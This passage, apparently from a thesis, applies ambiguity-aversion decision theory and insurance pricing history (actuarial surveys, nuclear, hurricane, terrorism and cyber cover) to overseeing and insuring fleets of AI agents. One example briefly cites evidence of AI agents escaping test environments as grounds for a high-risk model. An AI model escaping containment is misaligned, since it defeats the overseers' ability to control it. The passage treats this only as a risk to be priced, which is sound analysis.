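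Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes the two doubts in practice by asking whether a person expects enough evidence to lead her to settle on one of the listed models. If she does, she faces ambiguity. If she thinks she might never settle on any of them, she also fears misspecification. An overseer of agents that change every few months is surely in the second position. The thesis uses a more general form of the criterion, which includes the worst-case rule and the smooth rule as special cases.

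Because the penalty is relative entropy, the protective belt cannot cover a loss that every listed model rules out, whatever finite λ is chosen. The general theory allows other measures of distance, and an analyst could choose one without this defect, but she would lose the simple formulas. λ is also another number that somebody has to choose.

### Two applications to climate policy

Climate economists have put the smooth rule into large numerical models and measured how much difference it makes. Nobody has a comparable record for AI oversight. *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010) took 20 published probability distributions for how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, gave each the same credence, and fed them into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. It compared fixed emissions paths with business as usual, rather than searching for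 the best policy, and expressed the benefit of each path as a percentage change in a constant level of consumption.

Limiting carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level was worth 0.63% of consumption with no ambiguity aversion and 0.76% with an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 50. For a stricter limit of 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, the benefit rose from 0.09% to 0.25%. These figures assume that nobody ever learns which distribution is right. A coefficient of 50 is extreme, since the researchers consider 5 to 10 plausible. The benefit rose almost linearly with the coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the value of the looser limit.

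A different assumption about damage changed the result completely. In standard DICE, 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of world output. The researchers also tried Weitzman's alternative, in which the cost is about the same at low temperatures but reaches 25% at 5°C. Limiting carbon dioxide was then worth tens of per cent of consumption, and ambiguity aversion, even at a coefficient of 10, raised that figure substantially for most levels of risk aversion. With mild damage, the 20 distributions led to similar economic futures, so there was little disagreement for ambiguity aversion to act on.

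Berger and colleagues did look for the best policy. They used interviews with 12 climate scientists about how likely the Atlantic's main circulation was to collapse at different levels of warming. One scientist did not estimate this chance, three put it at zero at every level of warming, and two put it at 90% at 6°C. Berger and colleagues weighted the experts equally and assumed that a collapse would permanently cost 20% of output.

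The table shows how much more the best policy cuts total emissions between 2010 and 2100 than it does in standard DICE, which has no catastrophe. The coefficient of risk aversion is 4 throughout.

| Aversion to model uncertainty | Extra cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1% |
| 4 (same as risk aversion) | 23% |
| 10 | 26.6% |

Compared with plain averaging, ambiguity aversion adds about 3.6 percentage points. The possibility of a collapse, averaged in the ordinary way, accounts for the other 23. Going from a coefficient of 0 to 10 adds 6.5 points, but that range starts below neutral. In this version of the rule, a person is neutral toward disagreement when the two coefficients are equal, so a coefficient of 0 describes somebody who likes it. The effect is also larger when the collapse is worse. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 10 reduced the remaining emissions by 8.1% in the main case,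 by 1.3% if a collapse cut output by 10%, and by 19.8% if it cut output by 30%.

Berger and colleagues then asked whether the experts' disagreement or the policymaker's attitude to it mattered more. They tested hypothetical experts who disagreed by the same amount at every temperature, and found that even very strong aversion to disagreement made almost no difference to the policy. The real experts mostly agreed that little warming meant little danger, but disagreed about what would happen at 4°C or 6°C. Cutting emissions therefore moved the world towards conditions on which they agreed. The fleet's safeguard also moves the fleet towards conditions on which there is more agreement, since it removes 99% of the variance.

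Ambiguity aversion can also count against a precaution. Millner and colleagues prove that it raises the best level of abatement when abatement brings the models' predictions closer together, and lowers it when abatement drives them apart. Suppose a cheaper safeguard for the fleet, a filter, prevents 90% of failures if the low or middle model is right and none if the high model is right. The filter is worth $324,000 when the overseer averages across the models, but only about $126,000 at θ = 0.3, because it helps only under the models where losses are already small. At a price of $200,000, an overseer who averages would buy it and a more ambiguity-averse one would not. An overseer should therefore check whether a safeguard still works under the model she fears most before assuming that a cautious rule favours it.

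### Finding a value for theta

The decision about the fleet changes at a theta of 0.13, so someone has to judge whether theta is above or below that. Berger and colleagues admit that few estimates of ambiguity aversion exist. The most common source is bets on urns. Millner and colleagues took their range of 5 to 10 from Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger, who assumed, based on experiments, that people would give up 10% of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown odds. The resulting coefficient applies to a curve other than the exponential one, and Millner and colleagues warn that it depends on how the analyst scales utility.

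Converting such a result into a value of theta is error-prone, because the same percentage premium implies a different theta at different stakes. Suppose an insurer holds a contract with an expected loss of either zero or $10 million, gives each possibility a credence of one half, and would pay $5.5 million to be rid of it. That is 10% above the average and implies a theta of about 0.04, at which the fleet's overseer would decline the safeguard. If the expected loss were instead zero or $1 million and the insurer would again pay 10% extra, theta would be about 0.4, and the overseer would install it. A 10% discount on a $100 laboratory ticket implies a theta of about 4,000, which for the fleet is practically the worst-case rule. With the exponential curve, only bets of roughly the same size as the real decision are useful for estimating theta.

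Past decisions involve real stakes, but we can infer theta from them only if we know the decision-maker's credences. An overseer who once paid $3 million for the same safeguard on an identical fleet has a theta of at least 0.25 if her credences were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But if she gave the low model 0.4 and the high one 0.3, she would have paid as much without any ambiguity aversion. Economists have the same problem when they infer the coefficient from asset prices. One study found a value of 8.9, but such estimates depend on assumptions about what investors believed.

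A third approach is to try a value and inspect what it implies. Hansen and Sargent treat the choice of penalty as a question outside the decision theory and suggest judging it by how statistically plausible the shifted probabilities look. For the fleet, a theta of 0.3 means the overseer evaluates the unprotected agents as if the high model had a weight of 0.66. A real failure would raise her credence in that model to 0.74, so at 0.3 she treats an untested fleet almost as though it had already failed once. At 0.1 the weight is about 0.22, which a reasonable person might actually believe. At 1 it is above 0.99, and she might as well use the worst-case rule. This test seems more useful than the other two because it turns "0.3 per million dollars", which a board cannot debate, into a question it can debate, which is whether a fleet should be treated as if it had failed.

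Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, denies that theta belongs to the person, which would make the first two approaches worthless. His thought experiment adds a second urn to Ellsberg's. The second urn holds 90 balls, 30 labeled r and the rest labeled b or g in an unknown mix. Somebody draws one, and its label determines the contents of the first urn, which holds three balls. One of the three is always red. The other two are one blue and one green if the label was r, both blue if it was b, and both green if it was g.

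Anyone who dislikes unknown odds should prefer a bet on label r to a bet on label b. But a label amounts to a model of the first urn, and the smooth rule assumes that people bet on models using ordinary credences, with no aversion to ambiguity. Epstein finds this backwards, since people know less about the labels than about the colours. He then supposes the bettor learns that the second urn has at least 20 balls of each of the labels b and g. A bet on blue should now look better, because less is unknown. Yet by symmetry her credence in each label is still one third, so φ, her attitude to ambiguity, must have changed. An attitude that changes with the urn cannot be measured on one urn and applied to financial markets.

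Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left the important uncertainty out of his list of models. The bettor learns something about the contents of the second urn, so each possible mix of labels has to be a model. They work through a version with six balls, two labelled r. The chance of drawing blue from the first urn ranges from 1/9 to 5/9 across the five possible mixes. If the bettor learns that there is at least one b and one g, that rules out two mixes and narrows the range to between 2/9 and 4/9. With the same φ, the bet on blue becomes more attractive and a bet on r beats a bet on b, as Epstein thinks should happen.

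The reply succeeds against the example, but it makes theta depend on how the analyst describes the problem. In the fleet example, the credence of 0.1 in the high model is a guess, but the smooth rule treats it as being as firm as the odds of a known urn. An overseer who doubts it would have to list finer models, such as one for each view of how much the escapes from test environments prove, and the same theta might then give a different answer. The reply also shows only that an attitude could stay the same across settings. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who dislike unknown urns dislike unknown AI systems to the same degree.

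A related complaint is that bets on which model is right can rarely be settled, because nobody announces the answer. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth rule without such bets, using choices among ordinary actions. The special case they study requires a decision-maker who believes that data could eventually reveal the true model. That assumption fits repeated draws from an urn better than it fits AI agents that change before enough data can be collected.

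### A steep curve and an unlikely model

The smooth rule removes the jump at the cutoff. Suppose the overseer adds the model with a 50% chance of failure and scales down her other credences. If her credence in that model falls from 0.0051 to 0.0049, the value of the unprotected fleet at θ = 0.3 goes from $32.4 million to $32.3 million. Unfortunately, both figures are far above the $3.70 million she gets without this fourth model. The model's expected loss of $50 million enters the formula as e^15, or about 3.3 million, so even a very small credence in it raises the result substantially. At a credence of one in a thousand the result is still $27 million, and at one in a million it is $6.1 million.

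A less steep curve works better. One candidate squares each model's expected loss, averages the squares weighted by credence, and takes the square root. It belongs to the same family as the curve Millner and colleagues used. The table gives the value of the unprotected fleet when the fourth model has a credence of 1%.

| Rule | Three models | With the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $1.36 million | $1.85 million |
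| Squares | $3.21 million | $5.93 million |
| Exponential, theta 0.3 | $3.70 million | $34.6 million |
| Worst-case rule | $10 million | $50 million |

With three models, the two curves are hard to tell apart, and both favour the $2 million safeguard. With the fourth added, they differ by a factor of nearly six, so an analyst who checked her curve only against the original list would miss the danger. The overseer's decision about this safeguard is the same either way, but an insurer's price would change, and so would an overseer's decision about a safeguard that costs $10 million.

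The squared curve has its own weakness, which the exponential doesn't share: adding the same fixed cost to both options can change the decision. Suppose the analyst includes $20 million of salaries that the firm pays whether or not it buys the safeguard. The total is then $21.56 million without the safeguard and $22.14 million with it, so the overseer declines the safeguard because of salaries that have nothing to do with the agents. Anyone who uses this curve has to decide which costs count before seeing the result. Otherwise, a firm could avoid a safeguard by adding its payroll to the calculation.

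## How insurers have priced risks without a track record

Insurers were pricing coverage for nuclear reactors long before economists had axioms for ambiguity aversion. Since the 1980s, researchers have also asked actuaries and underwriters to price hypothetical risks, varying only whether experts agree about the probability. These surveys isolate the effect of disagreement better than any market does, but the respondents have no money at stake.

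### What actuaries charge when experts disagree

In *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) had people price insurance as buyers and as sellers. The sellers were more averse to ambiguity than the buyers, and the buyers preferred the ambiguous version when a loss was likely.

Their next survey measured how much ambiguity adds to the price. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, wrote to the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society and analysed answers from 469 of them, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average. Each actuary advised a fictional computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a component that would cost $100 to repair. The researchers told some actuaries that experts agreed on the probability of a breakdown. They gave others the same number as a "best estimate", but said that the experts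 disagreed and that the actuaries should have no confidence in it. They also varied the probability, the number of computers and whether breakdowns were independent. When breakdowns were not independent, all the machines shared one possible flaw, so either every component would fail or none would.

The table shows the median price for 100,000 computers as a multiple of the expected loss, based on figures from *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993).

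| Probability of a breakdown | Independent, experts agree | Independent, experts disagree | Shared flaw, experts agree | Shared flaw, experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The typical actuary asked for little more than the expected loss when the experts agreed. But when the experts disagreed about the probability of a shared flaw, and the best estimate was 1%, the actuary charged as if it were 11%.

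A shared flaw tests ambiguity aversion better than independent breakdowns do. It makes the warranty a single all-or-nothing bet, like cover for one fleet. An insurer that averages the experts' probabilities would then charge the same price whether or not they disagree, however much it dislikes risk. When breakdowns are independent, as with cover for many fleets, disagreement makes the total loss more variable, so risk aversion alone could justify some surcharge.

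Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, so the individual multiples are rough, but the averages across all the versions show the same pattern. With independent breakdowns, the expected loss was 85% of the quoted price when the experts agreed and 56% when they disagreed. With a shared flaw, the figures were 60% and 36%. Six actuaries refused to quote any price, and five of them had received the version with a shared flaw and a disputed probability. That version most resembles thousands of AI agents running on one system.

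### A multiplier on the expected loss

Seventy of the actuaries explained their reasoning on the questionnaire, and all started from the expected loss. Twenty charged exactly that amount. Fifteen multiplied it by a factor to allow for the risk, and five added a fraction of the standard deviation. The other 30 quoted more than the expected loss without explaining how they chose the price.

The actuaries used simple multipliers to price disputed probabilities. For a $100,000 loss with a disputed probability of 1%, one actuary multiplied the $1,000 expected loss by 100/70 and rounded to $1,450. For a disputed probability of 65%, the same actuary used 100/80. Another multiplied by 1.25 when the probability was disputed and by 1 when it was agreed, and labelled the 1.25 "conf factor", presumably for "confidence".

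Multiplying the fleet's averaged expected loss of $1.36 million by 100/70 gives $1.94 million, about the same as the smooth rule at a theta of 0.1. The smooth rule's surcharge would shrink automatically if the three models moved closer together, but the actuary would have to decide to change the multiplier. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no guidance in the actuarial literature on how large the multiplier should be. Twenty years later, Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, still thought that nobody had codified the practice, although their evidence was the 1992 survey.

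Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that the prevailing ways of pricing catastrophes leave out ambiguity about the models. This is compatible with the surveys if a computer model produces the expected loss and a person then raises the price by judgement. In that case, an outsider who sees only the final premium cannot tell how much of it was added for ambiguity.

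### Underwriters and reinsurers

An actuary usually recommends a price, and an underwriter then decides whether to offer the cover and what to charge. For very large losses, the underwriter may need reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed actuaries and underwriters. They approached 190 companies, received 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 of them, and published the full results in 1995.

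The underwriters priced a $1 million loss with a 1% probability, so the expected loss was $10,000 in every version. In some versions the experts disagreed about the probability. In others the size of the loss was uncertain, with the possible amounts spread evenly around $1 million. The table shows the average premiums that the underwriters' answers imply.

| Risk | Both known | Probability disputed | Loss uncertain | Both in doubt |
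|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

When only the probability was disputed, premiums rose by between 19% and 54%, much less than the ninefold increase for the shared-flaw warranty at the same probability. The effect varies too much for any one multiplier from these surveys to be taken as the price of ambiguity. For earthquakes, uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered slightly more than uncertainty about its probability.

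The reinsurers priced a layer of losses above a threshold, with a 0.5% chance of a claim. Disagreement raised their prices by 26% to 69%. Only 123 of the 1,390 contacted replied, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers about how they made decisions. When experts disagreed about the probability, or the risk was unfamiliar, reinsurers would generally write the policy but might charge more. When they thought they were missing something important, or could not tell how good the information was, they tended to refuse at any price.

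Kunreuther and colleagues link these refusals to adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are bad risks to be the most eager to buy insurance. The refusals also fit the distinction between ambiguity, where known models disagree, and misspecification, where all the models may have omitted something. The reinsurers would price ambiguity but not misspecification. A firm that wants to insure its AI agents might therefore gain more by giving the insurer access to its logs than by commissioning another estimate of the probability of failure.

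Surcharges can also compound as a risk passes from one professional to the next. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 50% for the same disagreement, without knowing the others have, the final price is about 3.4 times the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments to underwriters, which would make this double counting easier to catch.

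### Conflicting experts and shared ranges

Experts can leave a probability ambiguous by all giving the same wide range, or by each giving a confident figure that the others reject. The fleet's three models disagree in the second way. One reason to expect insurers to charge more in that case is that confident contradiction suggests at least one expert is incompetent, whereas a shared range suggests only that the question is hard.

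To test this, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, surveyed 80 people at US insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries. The respondents priced cover for 1,000 homes, with a claim of $100,000 for each home that was severely damaged. Two modelling firms advised them on the yearly probability of such damage. Either both firms estimated 1%, or both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. The table shows the average premium per home (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high quotes).

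| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, conflict between experts raised premiums by 4.5% more than a shared range did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Conflict raised premiums more for floods and hurricanes, though again not significantly, and significantly less for fires. Cabantous's earlier survey of French actuaries, published in 2007, found that conflict raised premiums more than a shared range did. Together, the two surveys do not support a general rule that insurers should, or do, charge more because experts disagree.

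Insurers' expectations may explain part of the difference between hazards, since people who expect experts to disagree have less reason to blame them for it. When the two firms agreed about fire, every respondent considered them competent, but only 60% did when the firms conflicted. For hurricanes, about half of those who saw the firms agree found the agreement unusual.

The survey's main result, that either kind of ambiguity raised premiums by 25% to 30%, is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it seems. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that simply averages them has an expected loss of $1,250 per home, not $1,000. Adding the 28% margin that these insurers charged when the firms agreed gives a premium of $1,601, almost exactly what they quoted for the shared range. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the average expected loss from each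 premium, but they used $1,125 instead of $1,250, which overstates the remaining surcharge.

Averaging explains the medians less well. The median insurer charged $1,000 when the firms agreed and $1,925 when they conflicted, which is 54% above the averaged loss. Some respondents probably averaged the firms' figures, and others probably planned for the higher one. The warranty survey avoids this problem because its actuaries received the same best estimate whether or not the experts agreed.

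### Nuclear reactors and leaking tanks

Civilian nuclear power was the first large test of how to insure an unprecedented technology. In 1957, American insurers formed pools that together offered about $60 million of liability cover per reactor, more than they had ever committed to a single risk. A government study published that year estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage. No insurer would cover the difference, and no company would build reactors while exposed to it.

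Congress filled part of the gap with the Price-Anderson Act. The government agreed to pay up to $500 million on top of the private cover, and the Act limited total liability for one accident to the combined $560 million. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's share with a second pool that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident at any plant. The worst accident so far at an American plant, Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

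The insurers capped their exposure at the start, before any disaster, because they saw that one accident could exceed their capital. The Act then made the industry insurable without making anyone more certain about the odds of an accident. It did this partly by declaring that operators would not be responsible for losses above $560 million, which would have fallen on the victims or on a later Congress.

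Few companies offered cover for underground storage tanks, because insurers didn't know the condition of a particular tank without an inspection, and cleaning up a leak might cost $7,500 or more than $1 million. Kunreuther and colleagues describe about 1.5 million regulated tanks in the United States holding petroleum or hazardous chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency thought that at least a quarter of them were leaking.

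States set up their own funds, which charged tank owners roughly a tenth of what a commercial insurer would have charged. Taxes on petrol distributors also paid for the funds, so the difference does not prove that the commercial price was ten times too high. Testing a tank cost only about $1,000 and could remove much of the ambiguity. Many small businesses still avoided testing, perhaps because a test might oblige them to pay for a clean-up.

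### Florida before and after Hurricane Andrew

Unlike reactors, hurricanes had a track record, but insurers relied too much on the recent part of it. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2019) reports that an average of 2.2 intense hurricanes a year formed in the Atlantic between 1944 and 1991, but only 1.5 between 1971 and 1991. An insurer that used only the later period would have underestimated the frequency by about a third. Insurers could also learn little from past claims about the many houses that Floridians had since built near the coast.

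Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and caused about $15.5 billion of insured losses, more than any earlier natural disaster. Around a dozen insurers failed. Others tried to drop customers in exposed areas, and Florida responded by restricting how many policies they could cancel. The state also set up an insurer for homeowners whom private companies refused, and in 1993 it created a fund to reinsure hurricane losses.

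Private money also returned, as investors put about $4 billion into new reinsurance companies in Bermuda within roughly a year. Insurers replaced averages of past claims with computer simulations of thousands of possible storms, and they began making homeowners pay for damage themselves up to the first few per cent of a house's insured value.

The simulations revealed the ambiguity but did not remove it. Dietz and Niehörster cite three modelling firms whose estimates of Florida's 1-in-250-year loss ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion. So a market can work even when experts' estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, provided insurers have enough capital and someone else bears the worst of the loss.

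### Terrorism cover and the federal backstop

Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers covering a risk they had not priced. Before September 2001, they neither charged for it nor excluded it from their standard commercial policies, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*. They had warnings in 1993, when a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center, and in 1995, when another destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City.

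The attacks of 11 September cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which paid much of the bill, stopped covering terrorism, and most insurers then did the same. Before the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport had $750 million of terrorism cover for $125,000 a year. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, about 276 times the price per dollar of cover. If each premium had equalled the expected loss, the yearly chance of a total loss would have gone from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 22.

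Underwriters are unlikely to have believed that O'Hare would probably suffer such an attack within a generation. The first price was too low because they had barely considered terrorism when setting it, so the increase exaggerates how much anyone's beliefs changed. The second price also had to cover the cost of scarce capital as well as the risk.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed in November 2002, required US insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. In return, the government would initially pay 90% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, with a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme. The government charged nothing in advance, although it could recover some of the money later through a levy on policyholders. Cover became widely available again. Congress has extended the programme several times, which suggests that the passage of time alone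 did not make private insurers willing to cover the largest attacks.

### Cyber insurance and ransomware

Cyber insurers charged for their risk from the beginning, but other insurers covered cyberattacks without meaning to. In 2017, the NotPetya malware disabled computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers argued that the policies excluded the attack as an act of war, but New Jersey courts disagreed. An insurer can thus estimate reasonably well how often an event happens and still be badly wrong about whether its policies cover it.

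Dedicated cyber policies looked profitable until ransomware attacks multiplied. In the United States, claims on these policies used up less than half of the premiums in 2019, then roughly two-thirds in both 2020 and 2021. The broker Marsh reported that American customers paid on average 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers lowered the amount they would pay and made customers share ransomware losses. They also began refusing applicants who lacked basic protections, such as two-step login for staff and backups that an attacker cannot reach.

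Cyber insurance prices were falling again by 2023, and no government had agreed to pay for the largest losses. The required protections probably contributed to the recovery along with the higher prices, but the two came in together, so their effects are hard to separate. No cyberattack has yet caused an insured loss on the scale of Hurricane Andrew or the 11 September attacks, so whether the market could survive one without public money is untested.

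### How far the cases share a pattern

Insurers covered terrorism for free until they suffered a huge loss. They then withdrew, and returned once the government had limited their exposure. Florida's hurricane market followed nearly the same pattern, except that insurers had charged too little instead of nothing. The other markets fit this pattern less well. Nuclear insurers limited their cover before any accident, tank insurers stayed away although no single disaster had prompted them to, and cyber insurers raised their prices and tightened their terms without a public backstop.

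All of these markets have limits on what one policy or one event can cost. Those where a single cause could exhaust private capital also have pooling and state support. A first large loss often prompts insurers to act, but in the nuclear case they acted before one. Insurers that now exclude AI from their general policies are also acting before a loss on that scale, although the remaining silent cover looks more like terrorism cover before 2001.

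These histories are also a biased sample, because people write about markets that broke down. If insurers covered a new technology for decades without charging for it and nothing happened, hardly anybody would have studied it. The cases therefore show how unpriced cover can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### Explanations other than ambiguity aversion

An insurer can charge more for a disputed risk even if it doesn't dislike ambiguity. Larry Berger and Howard Kunreuther argued that insurers put safety first, setting the largest probability of insolvency they will tolerate and accepting a new risk only at a premium that keeps them below it. The idea goes back to a 1973 analysis of underwriting by James Stone. Kunreuther and colleagues report that Berger and Kunreuther showed premiums are higher with this constraint than without it. Regulators reinforce this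 caution, since they may look more closely at an American insurer whose premiums exceed three times its surplus, the money it holds beyond what it owes.

Disagreement tightens this constraint because it makes very bad years more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses against independent fires that cost $100,000 each, and will accept at most a 1-in-200 chance of running out of money. If experts agree that each house has a 1.25% chance of a fire each year, the insurer needs enough money to pay 22 claims. If one expert says 0.5% and another says 2%, and the insurer gives both estimates equal weight, it still expects 12.5 claims but needs enough to pay 31. It therefore needs $900,000 more, and investors will want a return on that money.

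Walker and Dietz describe a more cautious insurer, which keeps its chance of ruin below its limit under every model in its set. In this example, it needs enough capital to pay 32 claims, only one more than the insurer that averages. Nearly all of the additional capital comes from disagreement among the models rather than from the worst-case rule. A large ambiguity load in a real premium could therefore come from an insurer that is neutral towards ambiguity.

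This explanation does not cover all of the survey evidence. Cabantous and colleagues told their respondents to leave out the cost of capital, so anyone who followed the instructions had another reason for a surcharge. The explanation also fails for the warranty with a shared flaw. The averaged chance of having to pay for every computer is the same whether or not the experts agree, so an insurer that looked only at that average would need the same capital in both cases. To charge more when the experts disagree, it would have to apply its limit to each model separately or have some other reason.

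One such motive is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins a contract tends to be the one who underestimated its cost. Suppose three insurers quote for the fleet, each believing a different model and charging the expected loss under it. The firm will buy from the one that charges $0.1 million. The expected loss averaged over the models is $1.36 million, so the winner should expect to lose $1.26 million a year. An insurer that understands this will raise its quote when rivals may have different models, and by more when the models differ more, so competition, which normally lowers prices, raises them here.

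Personal incentives also favour caution. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, but a manager whose employer fails may lose their career. Actuaries have to justify their figures to underwriters, and nobody is likely to criticise them for a cautious estimate of a risk the company then declined.

Market prices reflect all of these motives, as well as the number of competitors and uncertainty about the law. The tank insurers had to guess what courts would make them pay, and they had few rivals to undercut them. The timing of price changes offers a partial test. If prices fall when new capital arrives, even though experts still disagree as much as before, then a shortage of capital helped cause the earlier increase. The return of investors after Andrew suggests that this happened with hurricane insurance.

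A price increase straight after a disaster is weaker evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity, because the disaster is also evidence about the risk itself. For the fleet, one serious failure raises the averaged probability from 1.36% to 7.6%. An insurer that only updated its credences would charge more than five times as much for the following year, even if its attitude to ambiguity hadn't changed.

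The surveys are reasonable evidence that insurers are averse to ambiguity, since the shared-flaw warranty removed the usual effects of risk and involved no disputed legal liability. But they don't establish how large the aversion is, and market premiums can't either. An analyst who calculated theta from the price of terrorism cover at O'Hare would mistake the cost of scarce capital for ambiguity aversion and overestimate theta.

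### Why an overseer should not copy an insurer

*Paying the Price* (Kunreuther, 1998) explains that insurers cover only risks they regard as insurable, and that refusing a risk costs them no more than the profit they might have made. The risk remains after they refuse it, as in Florida, where houses were still exposed to hurricanes after insurers cancelled the policies. An overseer who declines to decide about a fleet of AI agents still either lets it run or stops it, and the public bears the consequences either way.

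An insurer also cannot lose more money than it has. Suppose an insurer with $150 million covers ten fleets for $100 million each, and all ten run on the same AI system, so either all of them fail or none do. A failure would cost $1 billion, but the insurer could pay only $150 million. At the averaged probability of 1.36%, society's expected loss is $13.6 million a year and the insurer's is about $2 million. If regulators and customers did not check whether the insurer could pay, it could sell the cover for far less than the harm it expects the agents to cause.

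A premium can therefore be a poor measure of the harm that agents would do. It may include capital costs, protection against the winner's curse and managers' concern for their careers, and it leaves out losses above the policy limit and losses to people who have no claim on the policy. An overseer would have to correct for both the additions and the omissions, so she would do better to ask for the models and estimates behind the price.

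The conditions that insurers attach to cover are more directly useful. Cyber insurers learned which protections to demand by paying claims when those protections were missing, and an overseer can require the same protections of firms that never buy insurance. Here too, the insurer's interest is narrower than the public's, because an insurer will not insist on a safeguard that prevents only losses above the policy's limit.

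A government that promises to cover the largest losses for free makes insurance available, but it also relieves firms of part of the cost of their own risks, which weakens their incentive to reduce them. Kunreuther and colleagues favour three layers of cover for earthquakes and storage tanks. The owner pays the first part of any loss, and so has a reason to prevent it. Private insurers or a mutual pool pay the next part. The government pays only above a high threshold and charges a fee that can depend partly on how dangerous the insured activity is.

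## Setting a premium for AI agents

Whatever an insurer thinks about ambiguity, it has to quote one price. It can build that price from three parts:

premium = expected loss + (cost of capital × extra capital) + expenses.

The extra capital is the money the insurer must add to its reserves when it takes on the contract, so that its chance of running out stays below a chosen limit. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, sets that limit at 1 in 200 a year. Investors want a return on the capital they supply, assumed here to be 10% a year, and the capital load is the part of the premium that pays for that return. The calculations below exclude expenses such as staff, inspections and claims handling, because these depend on the insurer and not on the models.

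Suppose an insurer covers the fleet and nothing else. If it averages the three models in the ordinary way, the probability of failure is 1.36%. That is more than 1 in 200, so the insurer must hold the full $100 million. The premium is $1.36 million plus 10% of $100 million, or $11.36 million, and nearly nine-tenths of it pays for capital.

If the insurer uses logarithmic pooling instead, the probability of failure is 0.32%. That is less than 1 in 200, so the rule requires no capital and the premium is $0.32 million. The two ways of averaging the same three models produce prices that differ by a factor of more than 35. The gap is so large because the required capital jumps from zero when the probability passes 1 in 200. A fleet with a 0.49% chance of failure would cost $0.49 million to insure, while one with a 0.51% chance would cost $10.51 million. The insurer charging $0.32 million would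 also have almost nothing to pay with if the fleet failed.

### A hundred fleets

Most insurers spread their capital over many customers. Suppose this one covers 100 firms with identical fleets. The same model is right for all of them, and under any one model the fleets fail independently. The insurer expects 1.36 failures a year. If everyone agreed that each fleet had a 1.36% chance of failing in a year, the standard deviation of the number of failures a year would be about 1.2. Because the models give different probabilities, it is about 3.1. There is a 10% chance that the high model is right, in which case the insurer should expect about ten failures.

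The insurer needs enough capital to pay for five failures if the odds are agreed and 15 if they are disputed, which raises the premium from $1.86 million to $2.86 million per firm. The extra $1 million is an ambiguity load, which customers pay because the models give different odds. Like the insurer of 1,000 houses in the earlier example, this insurer charges the load without being averse to ambiguity.

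The load also changes what a safeguard is worth to the firms. If all 100 firms paid $2 million each for human approval, the premium would fall from $2.86 million to about $0.44 million. Each firm would save about $2.42 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. If everyone agreed on the odds, the saving would be only about $1.5 million. An overseer who averages the models would therefore decline the safeguard for a single fleet, but a firm paying this premium would buy it, provided the insurer passes on the whole reduction.

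### How cautious the capital should be

Dietz and Walker proposed a way for the insurer's attitude to ambiguity to enter the price. The insurer still averages the models to get the expected loss, but it uses the pessimism weight, a, to set its capital. It looks for the smallest sum x for which

a × (highest probability of losing more than x) + (1 − a) × (lowest probability of losing more than x) ≤ 1/200,

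where the highest and lowest probabilities are those given by any model in the set. They call an insurer neutral if a is one half and averse if it is higher.

For the 100 fleets, the rule requires capital for 18 failures at any weight from 0.5 to 1, which makes the premium $3.16 million per firm. The low and middle models give almost no chance of that many failures, so the high model alone determines the capital, and a neutral insurer holds as much as the most cautious one. For a single fleet, the rule requires the full $100 million at any weight above about 0.04.

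The weight matters more when losces come in many sizes, as hurricane losses do. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2019) applied the rule to about five million homes in Florida. It used 15 models of how often hurricanes form, derived from global climate models, and ran each through the same simplified program for estimating damage. The insurer had to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, paid 10% for capital and insured nothing else.

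| Basis of the Florida premium | Premium |
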